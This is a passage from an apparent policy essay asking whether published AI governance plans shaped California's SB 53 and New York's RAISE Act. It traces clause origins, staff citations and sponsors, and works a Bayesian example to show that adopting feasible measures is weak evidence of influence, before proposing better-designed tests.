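- Companies publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow, so that users can tell intended behaviour from faults.
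- Companies publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They may redact secrets, and no regulator has to approve the argument.
- The law protects whistleblowers, starting from the final text of SB 1047.

Three of the four have some counterpart in SB 53. The bill was closest to the proposal in July 2025, and later versions were less similar.

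| Ball and Kokotajlo, October 2024 | SB 53 with its July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as passed in September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the public when a model first reaches a major capability | Tell the attorney general when a model first crosses certain thresholds that the developer has set | No such duty; large developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Publish the model's intended goals and principles | Nothing | Nothing |
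| Publish the safety case | Publish risk assessments, with the reasoning behind the release of a dangerous model | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who handle serious safety risks |

The first row looks like the strongest sign of borrowing, because both texts rely on the company's own thresholds and on the first crossing, but lawmakers could have found the idea elsewhere. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, noted that such thresholds were already common among developers and quoted OpenAI and Google documents that use them. It presented the duty to report a first crossing as a natural addition once the bill required companies to disclose their thresholds.

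An unusual detail shared by both texts would suggest copying. The article's most unusual item is the second, on publishing a model's goals, and it never entered the bill. The other three were already widely discussed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) had called for transparent reporting requirements that January. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed case for reporting safety information to government, industry and civil society, and was published in conference proceedings one day after the Time article.

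Newsom's expert group cited Kolt and colleagues but not Ball and Kokotajlo's joint article. It also cited the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Kokotajlo had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. Kokotajlo's documented connection to the whistleblower section of the group's report is therefore through the letter, not the article.

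The article did reach people who follow AI policy. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted it in 2025 as part of a growing coalition for transparency. Someone on Wiener's staff may have read it too. Legislators rarely cite sources in their bills, so a missing citation would not rule this out. The evidence is consistent with the article having had a small influence or none.

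### Where California's text came from

Committee staff attributed the July amendments mainly to the expert group, describing SB 53 as an attempt to implement its recommendations. Wiener also credited the group. The diffusion camp has a better claim to influence than Ball and Kokotajlo do, because Arvind Narayanan reviewed the group's draft in March 2025, a month before he and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, and the final report cites at least seven papers that he co-wrote.

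Two details weaken that claim. The report relies on his earlier academic work and doesn't cite the plan. It draws on him and Kapoor most directly where it recommends legal safe harbours for outside researchers, and SB 53 doesn't include those safe harbours.

The group may be better evidence for a different kind of agreement. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047, and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported it, reviewed the group's draft. A law then followed from a text that people on both sides had worked on. This fits the agreement hypothesis, except that the governor commissioned the agreement himself, and reviewing a draft doesn't mean endorsing it.

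Anthropic has the best-documented claim to have influenced a particular clause. Its paper *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* mentioned annual revenue of $100 million as a possible cut-off, and the July analysis cites it as a precedent for the same threshold in SB 53. The clause entered the bill nine days after Anthropic published the idea. By September legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million, so the borrowed figure lasted only two months.

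Legislators then narrowed the bill. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that, to answer opponents, they had dropped independent audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower clause, made assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Encode said that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes the narrower whistleblower clause to bargaining with industry in the last weeks. The people documented as shaping the final text were officials and companies.

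The California group had even less influence on New York's legislature. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) dates the passage of the RAISE Act to 12 June, five days before the group published its final report. New York's influence on California is easier to see, since committee staff in California cited New York's audit requirement as a reason to add one to SB 53.

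### People who moved, and groups that sponsored bills

Ball is the clearest case of someone who wrote proposals and then took a government post. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. According to a note on the paper, Ball wrote it before joining the White House science office. He had left that office by the time SB 53 reached its final votes.

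If people brought their proposals into government, his arrival should have improved the chances of a federal transparency law. Congress has enacted none of his four measures, but that is weak evidence against this idea, because one adviser can't pass a law and his stay was short. Enactment would also have been hard to interpret, since administrations tend to hire people who already share their aims.

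Two earlier moves into government are more suggestive. Ian Hogarth, an investor, argued in the Financial Times in April 2023 that governments should slow the race to what he called God-like AI. Two months later the British government made him chair of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University wrote in 2020 about using export controls on chipmaking equipment to exploit America's lead in computing, and joined the White House in 2021, the year before the first chip controls. Neither man had written an end-to-end plan, and neither case involves agreement between camps. But the two cases suggest that any outside influence on the earliest measures came before the coded plans existed.

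Movement from policy to plans is just as visible. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California group's report in 2025 and co-wrote the diffusion camp's revised position in November 2026. People who help design a policy will probably endorse it if they later write a plan.

In California, outside groups sponsor bills alongside the legislator who introduces them. The CAIS Action Fund, which had direct ties to a plan, sponsored SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, none of which wrote a coded plan. Redwood Research, where Plan A's co-author Ryan Greenblatt works, was one of 16 groups that supported SB 53 at its April 2025 hearing, when the Senate committee had received no opposition. Redwood's support shows that people near the halt camp wanted the bill, but not that the bill needed their support.

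All these traces have the same limits. Staff may have added a citation after deciding what to do, and a conversation may have persuaded them without leading to a citation. The traces also come mostly from SB 53, which passed and left a long paper trail, while proposals that died before their first hearing left almost no record.

### How much should adoption change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule shows why a shared measure's success is weak evidence if authors choose feasible measures. All the numbers that follow are made up.

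Suppose measures are either easy or hard to pass. Without influence from the plans, governments adopt 80% of easy measures and 10% of hard ones. If agreement between camps influences governments, those figures rise to 90% and 40%. Suppose also that someone starts 20% confident that agreement has influence.

If authors pay no attention to feasibility, perhaps 30% of the measures they share are easy. The chance that governments adopt a shared measure is then:

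- with influence: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55
- without influence: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

After one adoption, confidence that the plans shaped policy rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.31), or about 31%. If authors favour feasible measures, so that 90% of the shared ones are easy to adopt, the chances of adoption with and without the plans' influence become 0.85 and 0.73, and confidence rises only to about 23%.

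| What happens to a shared measure | Chance with influence | Chance without | Confidence in influence, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments adopt it, and authors ignore feasibility | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| Governments adopt it, and authors favour feasible measures | 85% | 73% | 23% |
| Governments adopt one that was clearly hard to pass | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Governments reject one that was clearly easy to pass | 10% | 20% | 11% |

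American governments adopted all four measures. If authors ignored feasibility and the four adoptions were independent, that record would raise confidence from 20% to 71%. If authors favoured feasible measures, it would raise confidence to only about 31%. The real figure should be lower still, because two of the four measures became law in the same California statute.

As the last two rows of the table suggest, adopting one difficult measure would be stronger evidence that the plans shaped policy than adopting four easy ones, and the failure of a measure that nobody opposed would be strong evidence that they didn't. Among the real measures, independent audits come closest to a difficult measure that succeeded, but only two camps endorse them.

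### Designing a better test

A better test would start before governments act. Researchers would search widely for plans, including ones that nobody has written about, and have two people code them by fixed rules. They would then publish the dated table, so that the coding could not depend on which measures later passed. To avoid the problem of plans endorsing existing policy, they would also have to drop every measure that a government had already adopted in the place they were studying.

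The researchers would next register predictions with a probability and a deadline for each measure. Ball made one such forecast in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, putting the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September 2025 at roughly 75%. Newsom signed it one day before that deadline. The forecast's Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, where zero is perfect and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One good score means little, but the average over several dozen forecasts can separate useful predictors from useless ones.

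To account for feasibility, two groups could forecast whether the same measures would pass. Both would see a description of each measure, the positions of the companies it affects and the balance of parties in the legislature, but only the second would see which camps endorse it. If the second group's forecasts were no more accurate, agreement would add nothing to what an informed observer already knows. If they were more accurate, agreement would have predictive value, but possibly because plan authors are good judges of what will pass.

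Only a comparison between similar places can show influence. Researchers could pair states with similar legislatures, one where rival camps lobbied together and one where they didn't, and compare how their laws changed. If, hypothetically, the share of states with a transparency law rose from 10% to 30% where the camps campaigned together and from 10% to 25% where they didn't, the joint campaigns would account for at most five percentage points of the increase. California, New York and Illinois would be poor choices because their legislators read and copied each other's bills.

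Random assignment would be better still, but there are too few states. To detect a rise in adoption from 10% to 30% with the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a study would need about 59 states in each group. The country has over 7,000 state legislators, however. Researchers could send some of them a letter from a single camp, others a joint letter from rival camps and the rest nothing, and record who sponsors a bill on the subject. The difference in sponsorship between the two groups that received letters would measure what agreement adds to ordinary lobbying. Legislators talk to each other, so the estimate would probably be too low.

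Whatever the study's design, the researchers would have to track failures as closely as successes. Their list should keep shared measures that no legislator takes up and clauses removed from a bill before it passes, such as those on contractors and audits in SB 53.

The next few weeks are a convenient time to start, because Plan A and the diffusion camp's revised position are both public. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 and many state legislatures begin their sessions that month, so a table published by New Year would predate almost everything they do. It should leave out the chip measures in this year's defence act, because their outcome is already too easy to guess.
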